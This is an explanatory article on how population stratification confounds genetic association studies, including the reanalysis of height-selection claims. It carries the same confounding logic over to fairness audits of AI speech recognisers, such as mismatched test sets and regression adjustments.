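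Suppose the median statistic in a study is 0.52. Then λ is 0.52/0.456, or 1.14, and the researchers divide every statistic by 1.14. A statistic of 12 at one site falls to about 10.5, and its P value rises from 0.0005 to 0.0012.

Devlin and Roeder tested a more elaborate version of genomic control on simulated scans of 100,000 sites, ten of which affected the disease. In one scenario, the 1,000 cases were all about as closely related as second cousins, and the 1,000 controls were practically unrelated. An ordinary test found all ten real associations along with about 14,000 false ones. Genomic control produced one false association in every three scans but found only about half of the real ones.

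Dividing by λ shrinks real associations too, so the method inherently loses some power. *On the impact of relatedness on SNP association analysis* gives a formula for this loss. With a λ of 1.14, a real association that had a 70% chance of passing the GWAS threshold before correction would have a 57% chance afterwards.

The more serious weakness is that stratification inflates test statistics more at some sites than at others. Suppose a study has 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, and 60% of the cases but only 50% of the controls come from population 1, with the rest from population 2. If the two populations differ only subtly at most sites ($F$ = 0.007), λ is 1.14. A harmless allele with a frequency of 70% in population 1 and 30% in population 2 will have a frequency of 54% among cases and 50% among controls, and its test statistic will average about 7. Dividing by 1.14 leaves about 6.1, which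 still looks like evidence of an effect (P = 0.01). A site where the two populations have the same frequency needs no correction, but the researchers divide by 1.14 there too and may miss a real association.

Devlin and Roeder knew that their method works well only if λ is roughly constant. They argued that it would be if sites mutate at similar rates, natural selection has not favoured different alleles in different subpopulations, and $F$ does not vary much from site to site. From data on 122 genetic markers in Europeans, they estimated that $F$ averages 0.0006 with a standard deviation of 0.0012. They considered this variation small, although the standard deviation is twice the average. A uniform correction is too small at a site like the lactase gene, where allele frequencies vary widely across Europe.

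### Adjusting for each person's ancestry

The other methods allow a different correction at each site because they estimate the ancestry of each participant. Structured association, which dates from 2000, starts from the assumption that the participants descend from a small number of populations. A computer program uses the unrelated sites to estimate what share of each person's ancestry comes from each population, along with the allele frequencies in those populations. The probability that a randomly chosen copy of person $i$'s DNA carries the allele under test is then

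$$P_i = \sum_k q_{ik}\,p_k$$

where $q_{ik}$ is the share of person $i$'s ancestry that comes from population $k$, and $p_k$ is the frequency of the allele in that population. Someone with 70% of their ancestry from a population where the frequency is 0.6, and 30% from one where it is 0.2, has a probability of 0.48. Researchers fit this model twice, first with the same $p_k$ for cases and controls and then with separate values for each. If the second version fits much better, the allele is associated with the disease among people of the same ancestry.

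This can also reveal effects that a pooled analysis would hide, such as an allele associated with higher risk in one population and lower risk in another. But the calculation is slow with many sites, and *Theoretical Formulation of Principal Components Analysis* points out that the method suits distinct groups better than subtle, continuous variation. Much of Europe has no obvious boundaries at which to divide people.

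Principal components avoid this problem because they give each person a position on continuous axes. Price and colleagues introduced the standard method, EIGENSTRAT, in 2006. As *ETHNOPRED* describes it, the program subtracts from each person's genotype and trait the amounts that their position predicts, then checks whether the remainders are correlated.

In the invented example from the first section, one axis is enough to separate the two populations. In population 1, 60% of people carry the harmless allele and 2% are ill. A carrier's remainder for the allele is therefore 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and a non-carrier's is −0.6. For the disease, an ill person's remainder is 0.98 and a healthy person's is −0.02. Ill and healthy people within each population carry the allele equally often, so the remainders are uncorrelated and the false association disappears.

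For a measured trait such as height, researchers get the same estimate if they put the axes into a regression:

$$y_i = \beta g_i + \sum_d w_d a_{id} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s trait value minus the average, $g_i$ is the number of copies of the allele that person carries, and $\beta$ is the allele's effect. The person's position on axis $d$ is $a_{id}$, the weight $w_d$ is how much the trait changes along that axis, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder. The correction is large for an allele whose frequency changes steeply along an axis and almost zero for one whose frequency is the same everywhere.

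A few axes describe broad patterns of ancestry but miss cousins and other relatives. Linear mixed models use the genetic similarity between every pair of participants instead:

$$y_i = \beta g_i + u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \text{cov}(u_i, u_j) = \sigma_u^2 K_{ij}$$

The new term $u_i$ is the part of person $i$'s trait that varies with their overall genetic background. $K_{ij}$ measures how similar persons $i$ and $j$ are across the genome, and $\sigma_u^2$ measures how strongly the trait follows that similarity. The covariance, on the left of the second equation, measures how much $u_i$ and $u_j$ tend to be high or low together. If two people are closely related, the model already predicts similar traits for them, so their resemblance counts for less as evidence about the allele. Researchers often leave the chromosome under test out of $K$ because otherwise $u_i$ would include part of the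 allele's own effect.

Principal components are the main axes of this same table of similarities, so neither method can correct for a difference in ancestry if the sites used to compute $K$ contain little information about it.

### Separating confounding from many small effects

λ can exceed 1 even when a study has no problem with ancestry. Many traits depend on thousands of sites with small effects, and nearby alleles with no effect of their own show associations too. In a large study of such a trait, real effects raise test statistics across so much of the genome that the median rises as well. λ then grows with the sample size even if cases and controls are perfectly matched, and genomic control removes real associations.

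Linkage disequilibrium score regression, which geneticists introduced in 2015, is a way to tell the two apart. Linkage disequilibrium, or LD, is the association between alleles at different sites. A site's LD score is the sum of its squared correlations with the sites around it:

$$\ell_j = \sum_k r_{jk}^2$$

A site with a high LD score serves as a marker for many others, so it is more likely to be a marker for one that affects the trait. Real effects should therefore inflate the statistics most at sites with high LD scores. Stratification should inflate them equally at high and low scores, if differences in allele frequency between populations have nothing to do with LD. The expected statistic at site $j$ is

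$$E[\chi^2_j] = 1 + Nc + \frac{N h^2}{M}\,\ell_j$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $M$ is the number of sites, $h^2$ is the share of the variation in the trait that all the sites together explain, and $c$ is the contribution of confounding. Researchers plot the test statistics against the LD scores and fit a straight line. Its slope reflects real effects, and the point where it meets an LD score of zero, called the intercept, reflects confounding.

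Suppose that statistics average 1.25 at sites with an LD score of 20 and 2.25 at sites with a score of 120. The line through these points rises by 0.01 for each unit of LD score, so its intercept, the value at a score of zero, is 1.05. Without confounding the intercept would be 1, so confounding adds 0.05 to the average statistic and real effects account for the rest of the excess above 1. In a GWAS of schizophrenia with about 70,000 people of European ancestry, the average statistic was 1.61 and the intercept was 1.07. Confounding therefore explained only about 11% of the excess, whereas genomic control would have divided every statistic by 1.48.

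### The reversal on height

By the mid-2010s, researchers had good reason to think that these methods were adequate, since the strongest associations from large GWAS generally held up in new samples. But some of them had begun to use the results for a more demanding purpose. From 2012 onward, several groups reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. They calculated a polygenic score for each population,

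$$Z = \sum_l \beta_l\,p_l$$

where $\beta_l$ is the estimated effect of allele $l$ on height and $p_l$ is its frequency in the population. Average scores rose from south to north, and the rise was too steep to result from random changes in allele frequency. Many of the papers reported P values below 0.00001.

Most of these studies took their effect estimates from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies with a total of 253,288 people. Each of the 79 had adjusted for its own principal components. In March 2019, two papers published on the same day repeated the analyses with estimates from about 337,000 people of British ancestry in UK Biobank. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak et al., 2019) found that the gradient from south to north disappeared. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail,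 Maier et al., 2019) reached much the same conclusion. Some of the researchers had also worked on the original studies.

Sohail and colleagues compared 19 European populations using a statistic that would average about 18 if their scores differed only through random drift:

| Sites included in the score | Effects from GIANT | Effects from UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| All with P below 0.01 | 1,100 | 64 |
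| Only those past the GWAS threshold | 48 | 33 |

With GIANT's estimates and the larger set of sites, the probability of a value this large under drift alone was about 1 in 10²²⁰. Most of this evidence for selection disappeared when Sohail and colleagues switched to UK Biobank, and the rest disappeared when they used effects estimated from UK Biobank siblings. Most of the apparent selection had come from the weaker associations.

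GIANT's estimates mostly agreed with UK Biobank's, explaining 78% of the variation in UK Biobank's effects across 1,652 of GIANT's strongest sites. But Berg and colleagues found that alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have a more positive estimated effect on height in GIANT than in UK Biobank. This pattern accounted for only 6% of the variation in the differences between the two sets of estimates, which would hardly matter to someone looking for individual height genes.

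It matters for a polygenic score because the errors all push in the same direction. Let $d_l$ be the difference in the frequency of allele $l$ between north and south, and suppose that leftover stratification adds $b\,d_l$ to its estimated effect. The difference between the northern and southern scores is then

$$\sum_l (\beta_l + b\,d_l)\,d_l = \sum_l \beta_l d_l + b\sum_l d_l^2$$

where $\beta_l$ now stands for the true effect. Without selection, alleles that increase height are as likely to be more common in the south as in the north, so the terms of the first sum tend to cancel. The terms of the second sum are squares and cannot cancel.

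Suppose that frequencies differ by 5 percentage points at every site, true effects are 0.02 units in either direction, and the bias at each site is 0.001 units, a twentieth of the true effect. With 100 sites, the true effects would typically add up to a difference of about 0.01 between north and south, and the bias would add 0.005. With 1,700 sites, roughly the number in several of these scores, the true effects would typically add up to 0.04 and the bias to 0.085. The bias would then account for most of the difference between the populations, even though it is too small to notice at any one site.

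The same bias carries over when researchers calculate scores for people outside the original GWAS, because the weights come from that GWAS. One assumption behind such scores, according to *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding*, is that the trait does not vary with ancestry in the original sample.

### Why the standard corrections were not enough

Berg and colleagues concluded that UK Biobank's main advantage was its relatively homogeneous sample, rather than more careful adjustment for ancestry. When they reran the analysis of British participants without any principal components, the signal of selection was still absent. When Sohail and colleagues included UK Biobank participants of all ancestries and made no correction, the bias resembled GIANT's.

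A mixed model did not fully compensate for a more varied sample either. Berg and colleagues also examined a mixed-model analysis of 459,000 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry, most of whom were also in the British sample. Some apparent signs of selection were stronger than in the British sample. Many of GIANT's component studies were also fairly small, and researchers need large samples to measure subtle differences in ancestry. Each study could leave a little stratification behind, and combining 79 of them would not remove it.

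One reason the original finding had looked safe was that it was replicated in about 17,500 pairs of siblings, a design that should be immune to stratification. However, Berg and colleagues noticed that in these data the older genetic variant appeared to increase height at 1,201 of the 1,642 strongest sites, rather than at about half of them as expected. In November 2018 the sibling study's investigators reported that a software bug had left their released estimates uncorrected for population structure. In the corrected data the count was 851 of 1,699, and the signal of selection was gone.

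The other was a version of LD score regression. Researchers had used the Singleton Density Score, which estimates recent changes in allele frequency from nearby rare variants, to test whether alleles that increase height had recently become more common in Britain. The relationship between height effects and this score grew stronger with LD, as expected from real selection. But Berg and colleagues showed that differences in allele frequency between populations also tend to be larger at sites with high LD scores. A likely reason is that natural selection removes harmful mutations together with the DNA around them. Fewer ancestors then contribute to those stretches of the genome, and allele frequencies there drift further apart by chance. Stratification can therefore affect the slope as well as the intercept, although researchers had assumed that it affected only the intercept.

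Some evidence of selection on height remains. Sohail and colleagues found that the alleles most strongly associated with greater height had become more common in Britain, even when they estimated effects from siblings, though they were cautious about calling this real. In a later, larger sibling study, Howe and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) between alleles' recent increases in frequency and their association with height. The ordinary analysis of the same data gave 0.022. Selection may well have favoured taller people in Britain, but much more weakly than the first studies suggested.

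### Recent and local differences in ancestry

Even the British participants in UK Biobank are not a uniform population. A GWAS that treated their birthplace as a trait gave a λ of about 12. Zaidi and Mathieson (2020), in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores*, asked whether the usual corrections can deal with differences this fine. They simulated 9,000 people spread over a grid of 36 districts, which differed genetically about as much as regions of Britain do. In one version, the districts had always been partly separate, and in the other, they had split from a single population 100 generations (roughly 2,500 years) ago.

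Geneticists usually compute principal components from common variants, which in these simulations meant alleles with a frequency above 5%. Such alleles are mostly old, so if the districts separated recently, nearly all of them existed before the split and their frequencies have had little time to diverge. Rare alleles tend to be younger. Many arose in one district after the split and have not spread far, so rare alleles contain much more information about recent ancestry. In the simulations, the first 100 components of common variants together explained 50% of the variation along the main axis of rare variants when the districts had always been separate, but only 3% when they had split recently.

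Zaidi and Mathieson then gave everyone a trait that had no genetic cause but increased steadily from south to north. When the populations had separated long ago, adjusting for 100 components of either common or rare variants removed most of the false associations. When the separation was recent, only components of rare variants worked. Mixed models had the same problem because they also usually measure similarity from common variants. Researchers who lack data on rare variants can instead detect recent ancestry from long stretches of DNA that two people inherited from a recent common ancestor.

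Neither kind of component fully corrected for a local effect. In another simulation, the trait was higher in just one district, as might happen if a town had polluted water or a laboratory processed one batch of samples differently. Principal components describe gradual change across a map, and even 100 of them could not reproduce one isolated district. Rare alleles concentrated there showed false associations with the trait. Because only a few alleles were affected, the median statistic hardly changed, so the problem could not be detected from λ. This makes a false association with a rare variant hard to distinguish from a true one. Tests that count all the rare variants in a gene were more robust, since those variants usually come from different places.

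Uneven sampling also caused bias. In a simulation modelled on England and Wales, polygenic scores for people from Cornwall remained biased even after adjustment for rare variants. The sample contained only 17 people from Cornwall, whereas even sampling would have provided 250. The bias disappeared when Zaidi and Mathieson sampled every region equally.

Researchers often choose sites in an ordinary GWAS, which has a large sample, and then re-estimate their effects in siblings to protect against stratification. Zaidi and Mathieson found that this reduced the bias in polygenic scores but didn't eliminate it. The sibling estimates were unbiased, but the sites had been chosen in a GWAS that was more likely to pick alleles whose frequencies happened to follow the environment. The scores stopped tracking the environment only when they used siblings for both steps, and sibling samples are usually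 too small for that. They recommend that researchers publish their results under every correction they tried, test for associations with birthplace, and report how polygenic scores vary with geography and ancestry.

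## Can a mismatched test set make a fair AI system look biased?

A bias audit can find a false difference between groups just as a case-control study can find a false association. The group label corresponds to the allele, the system's errors correspond to the disease, and language, region, dialect or provenance (where, when and how someone collected the data) corresponds to ancestry. Suppose a speech recogniser makes more errors on recordings from one city, and one group's recordings come mostly from that city. The recogniser will then seem less accurate for that group, even if its error rate in that city is the same for every group.

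The two kinds of study usually run in opposite directions. Geneticists recruit people by disease and then count alleles, while auditors choose items by group and then count errors. But the problem arises in both designs under the same two conditions. Knowler and colleagues' study of the Gm haplotype ran in the same direction as an audit, since it compared diabetes rates in carriers and non-carriers.

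### The size of the false gap

Suppose that a test set combines items from two sources, X and Y, and that the system's error rate depends only on the source. It is $e_X$ on items from X and $e_Y$ on items from Y, whichever group they belong to. If a share $a$ of group A's items and a share $b$ of group B's items come from X, the two groups' error rates are

$$E_A = a\,e_X + (1-a)\,e_Y, \qquad E_B = b\,e_X + (1-b)\,e_Y$$

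Subtracting one from the other gives

$$E_B - E_A = (a-b)(e_Y - e_X)$$

The gap is the difference in source shares multiplied by the difference in error rates. If either difference is zero, there is no gap.

For example, let the system get 10% of items from X wrong and 30% of items from Y. Each group has 500 items, and 80% of group A's items but only 20% of group B's come from X:

| | Errors on X | Errors on Y | All errors |
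|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Group B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

The gap is 12 percentage points, or 0.6 × 0.2. Its standard error is about 2.5 points, so the gap is about 4.8 standard errors from zero (the z-score). Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than two audits in a million. An auditor who looked only at the last column would report strong evidence of bias, even though the system is equally accurate for both groups on each source. With ten times as many items, the z-score would be about 15.

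The formula also limits how much a confounder can explain. Neither factor can exceed 1, so the gap cannot be larger than either of them. This helps when auditors suspect a confounder but have no data on it. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, imagine a test set in which 1 in 20 men but only 1 in 100 women have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. Because the shares differ by 4 percentage points, the disease could create a gap of at most 4 points between men and women, even if the system failed on every recording of someone with Parkinson's and on no others, so it could not explain a gap of 12 points.

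### Hidden and reversed gaps

A mismatch can also hide a real gap. Suppose the system's error rates are 10% on source X and 30% on source Y for group A, and 22% and 42% for group B. If 80% of group B's items come from X, the easier source, but only 20% of group A's do, both groups have an overall error rate of 26%, and the system looks fair. If group B's error rates were 5 points higher than group A's on each source instead of 12, its overall rate would be 19%, and the system would appear to serve group B better.

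Geneticists can miss real associations for the same reason. *Genome-Wide Association Study Heterogeneous Cohort Homogenization via Subject Weight Knock-Down* gives a simulated example of a variant with an odds ratio of 1.65 in each of two populations. Pooling the populations hides the association because the variant is common in one and rare in the other. Both populations have roughly the same rate of disease, so a researcher who compared only those rates would see no problem. Likewise, auditors cannot rule out a hidden gap by checking only that the system's overall error rate is the same on both sources.

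In practice, groups may differ both in their sources and in how well the system serves them within a source. A standard way to separate the two is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition:

$$E_B - E_A = \sum_s (b_s - a_s)\,e_{A,s} + \sum_s b_s\,(e_{B,s} - e_{A,s})$$

Here $a_s$ and $b_s$ are the shares of each group's items that come from source $s$, and $e_{A,s}$ and $e_{B,s}$ are the groups' error rates on that source. The first sum is the part of the gap due to the groups' different mixes of sources, and the second is the part that remains within sources. This version uses group A's error rates to calculate the first part, but an auditor could equally well use group B's. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can reverse the conclusion.

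For example, with the original shares, 80% of group A's items and 20% of group B's come from X. Suppose group A's error rates are again 10% on X and 30% on Y, but group B's are 20% on both. The overall error rates are then 14% for group A and 20% for group B, a gap of 6 points. At group A's error rates, the difference in sources would by itself produce a 12-point gap, so once the auditor adjusts for it, the system appears to favour group B by 6 points. At group B's error rates, the difference in sources would produce no gap, so the system appears to disadvantage group B by 6 points. Both calculations are correct, but they weight the sources differently, and the system is worse for group B on X and better on Y. Quintero and colleagues found that such reversals do not come only from small samples, badly specified models or contrived numbers. Auditors can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the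 gap on each source separately.

### Simulated speech audits

In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021), Facebook researchers Liu, Veliche and Peng measured how often a mismatch would mislead someone auditing automatic speech recognition (ASR). Auditors usually compare groups by word error rate (WER), the number of transcription errors divided by the number of words spoken. The researchers simulated audits of two groups whose true WERs were equal, so the ratio between them should have been 1.

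Each simulated audit contained 5,000 ten-word utterances per group. The normal error rate was 5%, and an unspecified confounder raised it by about 11%, to 5.5%, in the utterances that had it. Liu and colleagues varied how common the confounder was in each group and simulated 1,000 audits per setting. They counted a false positive whenever the 95% confidence interval for the ratio excluded 1, which should happen in about 5% of audits.

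| Utterances with the confounder in each group | Average WER ratio without adjustment | False positives without adjustment | False positives after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% and 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% and 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

Even in the last row, the false gap is only about 0.4 percentage points (0.8 times about half a point, by the formula above). But each group contributed 50,000 words, enough to make a gap of that size statistically significant in most audits.

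Genetic simulations show a similar pattern. *Fine-Scale Patterns of Population Stratification Confound Rare Variant Association Tests* reports that nine tests for rare variants gave the expected rate of false positives when the simulated subpopulations had equal disease rates and contributed equally to the sample. Fairly small differences in disease rates raised that rate of false positives.

Liu and colleagues made their adjustment with a regression. The full version, a mixed-effects Poisson regression, is

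$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{f(i)} + \theta^{\top} x_{ij} + r_i$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ is the expected number of errors in speaker $i$'s utterance $j$, and $N_{ij}$ is the number of words in it. The effect of the speaker's group is $\mu_{f(i)}$. The confounders are in $x_{ij}$, and $\theta$ measures their effects. The actual number of errors follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. Because the equation uses logarithms, effects multiply: if $\mu$ is 0.1 higher for one group, that group's WER is about 11% higher than the other's when the confounders are the same. The term $\theta^{\top} x_{ij}$ does the same job as the axes of ancestry in a geneticist's regression.

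The last term, $r_i$, allows for people who are easier or harder to recognise than others in their group. The first simulation did not need it because every utterance was independent. In real test sets, one person often contributes many utterances, and treating them as independent is the same mistake as overlooking relatives in a genetic study.

A second set of simulations, without a confounder, measured the effect of this mistake. Each group's 5,000 utterances now came from either 500 or 100 speakers. The average WER ratio stayed at about 1, but the simple comparison gave false positives in 8.0% of audits with 500 fairly similar speakers and in 42.6% with 100 more varied ones. The mixed-effects regression kept the false-positive rate between 4.5% and 5.2%.

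Accounting for multiple recordings from the same speaker does not remove confounding, so auditors need a regression that includes both the speaker and possible confounders. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024), which introduced the Fair-Speech dataset, used a regression that included only a demographic group and the speaker. Its confidence intervals account for the repeated recordings, but its group comparisons can still reflect other differences between the speakers. The *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) leaderboard, which takes its test items from Fair-Speech, uses a regression that can include confounders.

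### Confounders that nobody recorded

The regression removed the false positives in the first simulation because Liu and colleagues gave it the confounder's exact value for every utterance. Auditors often lack this information. Herron and colleagues mention a speech dataset from the audio company Sonos that records ethnicity for only a small portion of its speakers. Ethnicity is related to the error rate among those speakers, but auditors cannot balance or adjust for it for the others.

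Another measurement can sometimes stand in for the missing one. In *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, Liu (2026) tested this on models that answer spoken questions. The experiment used 1,000 simple and 1,000 hard questions. A text-to-speech program read 80% of the simple questions in male voices and 80% of the hard ones in female voices. Liu then gave each question a random score, with an average of 6 for simple questions and 5 for hard ones, regardless of the voice. Average scores were about 12% higher for male voices (ratio 1.124, 95% confidence interval 1.103 to 1.144).

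Liu used the audio model under test to convert the text of each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the question's meaning. Liu then reduced the embeddings to eight principal components and adjusted for them in the regression, much as geneticists adjust for components of ancestry. The ratio fell to 1.00, even though the regression included no labels for question difficulty. This worked because the simple and hard questions had clearly different embeddings. It would not have removed a confounder that the text doesn't reflect, such as a bad microphone.

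### Opposite gender gaps on LibriSpeech

Liu and colleagues also audited a real speech recogniser for gender differences. They used two standard test sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The table shows men's WER divided by women's, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Analysis | Test-Clean | Test-Other |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) |
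| Allowing for repeated speech | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |
| Also adjusting for the text | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.33) | 1.19 (0.87 to 1.64) |

In a simple comparison, the recogniser is significantly worse for women on Test-Clean and for men on Test-Other. But the test sets contain only 40 and 33 speakers, so a few unusual voices could produce either result. Neither gap is significant once the regression accounts for variation between speakers.

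There may still be a gap. Allowing for repeated speech greatly widened the intervals but hardly changed the estimates, and the Test-Other data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer errors for men to 76% more. Adjusting for the text brought both estimates closer to 1, so men and women may have read passages of unequal difficulty, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

Liu found the same contradiction with Qwen2-Audio, a newer model. The simple ratios were 0.72 on Test-Clean and 1.16 on Test-Other. After adjustment for speakers and text, they were about 0.81 and 1.02, and neither differed significantly from 1. Liu attributes the original gaps largely to individual speakers and differences in text rather than to gender. The Test-Other results support this better than the Test-Clean results, in which men's estimated WER was still almost a fifth lower than women's after adjustment.

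Published audits of speech recognition also disagree about gender. Herron and colleagues list studies that found worse results for women, for men, or for each in different subgroups. They suspect that differences in method partly explain this, since most studies that test several recognisers find them biased against the same groups. They recommend averaging each speaker's errors before averaging across speakers, so that people with more recordings do not count for more.

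The number of speakers limits how small a difference an audit can detect. By one calculation, an audit needs about 35 speakers per group to reliably detect a 10-point difference in word error rate (WER), if individual speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would require four times as many. Recording each person for longer gives a better estimate of that person's WER, but it cannot make up for having too few people.

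### When the best possible predictor performs unequally

A test set can represent the population accurately and still show a gap between groups that no better model could remove. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) asked how a Bayes-optimal predictor of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone will develop a disease, would perform across groups. Such a predictor gives the true probability of the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, so no other predictor with the same information can do better.

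Suppose 10% of people with one set of characteristics will develop a disease, and 30% of people with another set will. The best yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everyone, which is wrong for 10% of the first type and 30% of the second. If the first type makes up 80% of group A and 20% of group B, the groups' error rates are 14% and 26%, as in the example with two sources. Only more information about each person could reduce these errors.

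This is an example of covariate shift. The groups contain different mixtures of people, but people with the same characteristics have the same chance of the outcome in every group. Comparing people with the same characteristics therefore removes the gap.

Under label shift, the outcome is more common in one group, but people with the same outcome have the same mix of characteristics in every group. If a test correctly classifies 90% of ill people and 80% of healthy people, 15% of its results will be wrong in a group where half the people are ill, and 19% will be wrong in a group where a tenth are ill. Comparing ill people across the two groups, and healthy people separately, shows that the test works equally well in both. This comparison can fail if the test uses the group label, because two people with the same characteristics may then get different predictions.

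Groups can also differ in ways that neither comparison removes. People in different groups who have the same recorded characteristics may still have different chances of the outcome, perhaps because of something missing from the data. A predictor that uses group membership can then predict the outcome more accurately than one that doesn't.

Selection is harder to deal with because it makes the data unrepresentative. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only 50% of those with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. If half of each group truly had the outcome, it would appear in 38% of the first group's records and 24% of the second's. A model that fitted these records perfectly would underestimate the risk in both groups, more severely in the second, but an audit on the same records would find the model's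 probabilities accurate for both. Auditors could discover the problem only if they knew something about how people were selected.

### Weighting the population to resemble a group

To test whether a factor explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a weighted version of the whole population. They call the factor $V$. It can be people's characteristics, the true outcome or the model's predicted risk. Each person's weight is proportional to $P(A=a \mid V)$, the share of people with the same value of $V$ who belong to group $a$. The weighted population then has the same mixture of $V$ as the group. The test statistic is

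$$T_a = \text{performance in group } a - \text{performance in the weighted population}$$

If it is zero, the difference in $V$ explains why the group's performance differs from that of the population.

In the two-source example, $V$ is the source. Group B supplies 20% of the items from X and 80% of those from Y, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. With 500 items from each source, the weighted error rate is

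$$\frac{500 \times 0.2 \times 10\% + 500 \times 0.8 \times 30\%}{500 \times 0.2 + 500 \times 0.8} = 26\%$$

Group B's own error rate is also 26%, so the difference in sources explains the whole gap.

These weights always lie between 0 and 1. Some alternatives divide by the probability of belonging to a group, which gives very large weights to people whose characteristics are rare in that group. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids such large weights by comparing performance over the range of characteristics that both groups share.

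Like matching, the method needs overlap, but a lack of overlap is less obvious. If all of group A's items came from X and all of group B's from Y, an auditor who tried to match items by source would find no matches. With this method, the weights for group B would be 0 and 1, so the weighted population would consist of group B alone, and $T_a$ would be zero however badly the system treated that group.

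Pfohl and colleagues applied their method to census survey data from California. One model predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted whether someone with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. Both outcomes varied by race and ethnicity. In the income data, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000. In the insurance data, 51% of Black people and 29% of Asian people had public insurance.

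Characteristics such as occupation, education and working hours explained much more of the performance differences between groups in predicting income than the recorded characteristics did in predicting insurance coverage. Adding race or ethnicity to the insurance model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of being insured depending on their group. The analysis cannot determine why, because nobody knows the full causal structure behind these data.

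Even if weighting removes a gap, the system may have a problem that its developers could fix. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can fail to detect a poorly fitted model. A model that ignores group labels gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, so under covariate shift it will pass the weighted comparison no matter how inaccurate it is.

Suppose the system in the two-source example has a 30% error rate on Y only because its developers trained it almost entirely on items from X, and better training would reduce this to 12%. The groups' error rates would then be 10.4% and 11.6%, and the gap would fall from 12 percentage points to 1.2. The weighted comparison shows no gap before or after this improvement, so auditors also need to look at the unweighted error rates. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*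 (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about poor audio quality. The harm is no smaller when poor audio explains a gap, but knowing the cause lets developers see that better noise removal might help.

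## How much of the racial gap in speech recognition comes from region and recording?

The best-known bias audit of speech recognition compared Black people from the eastern United States with white people from California. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. The WER was above 50%, a level at which a transcript could be considered useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

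The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), and the white speakers' came from Voices of California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and used propensity scores to match them on speaker age, speaker gender and snippet length. This left 2,141 snippets per group. They could not match on region or corpus, because neither corpus supplied speakers from both groups. The 16-point gap could therefore reflect race, region, the way each project recorded its interviews, or some mixture of these.

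The five interview sites differed a good deal:

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | Cassette, 2004 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital, 2016 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | Digital, 2016 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | Digital, 2014 | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | Digital, 2017 | 15% |

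### What the original checks rule out

Koenecke and colleagues first asked whether the Black speakers had said things that were harder to transcribe. They found 206 cases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same short phrase, such as "and then a lot of the". Averaged over the five systems, the WER for these phrases was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Errors were less common than in the full snippets, but the systems still made about twice as many for Black speakers.

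This identical-phrase test rules out vocabulary and grammar as the explanation for the gap on those phrases, and two other results suggest that they do not explain the overall gap either. The systems' vocabularies included 98% to 99% of the words each group used. Language models, which predict the next word in a text, also predicted the Black speakers' transcripts slightly better, perhaps because those transcripts contained fewer different words. But the phrases came from the same interviews as the rest of the speech, so the test cannot separate the effect of a speaker's pronunciation from the effects of the microphone, the room or the regional accent.

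African American English is a variety of English with its own regular pronunciations and grammar, which many but not all Black Americans speak. As a next check, a linguist counted its features in 150 of the Black speakers' snippets, 50 from each site, and divided by the number of words to get a dialect density. Snippets with a higher density had more errors. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, and the sites ranked in the same order by error rate. Black men also had a higher density than Black women (0.13 versus 0.096) and a higher WER (41% versus 30%).

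Koenecke and colleagues took this as evidence that dialect, rather than region, caused the gap. It makes a purely regional explanation less likely. But the site with the highest dialect density was also the only one with cassette recordings, so the tapes could account for part of the correlation. The check also included no white speakers, so we can't tell from it how well the systems would have transcribed white people from North Carolina or Washington.

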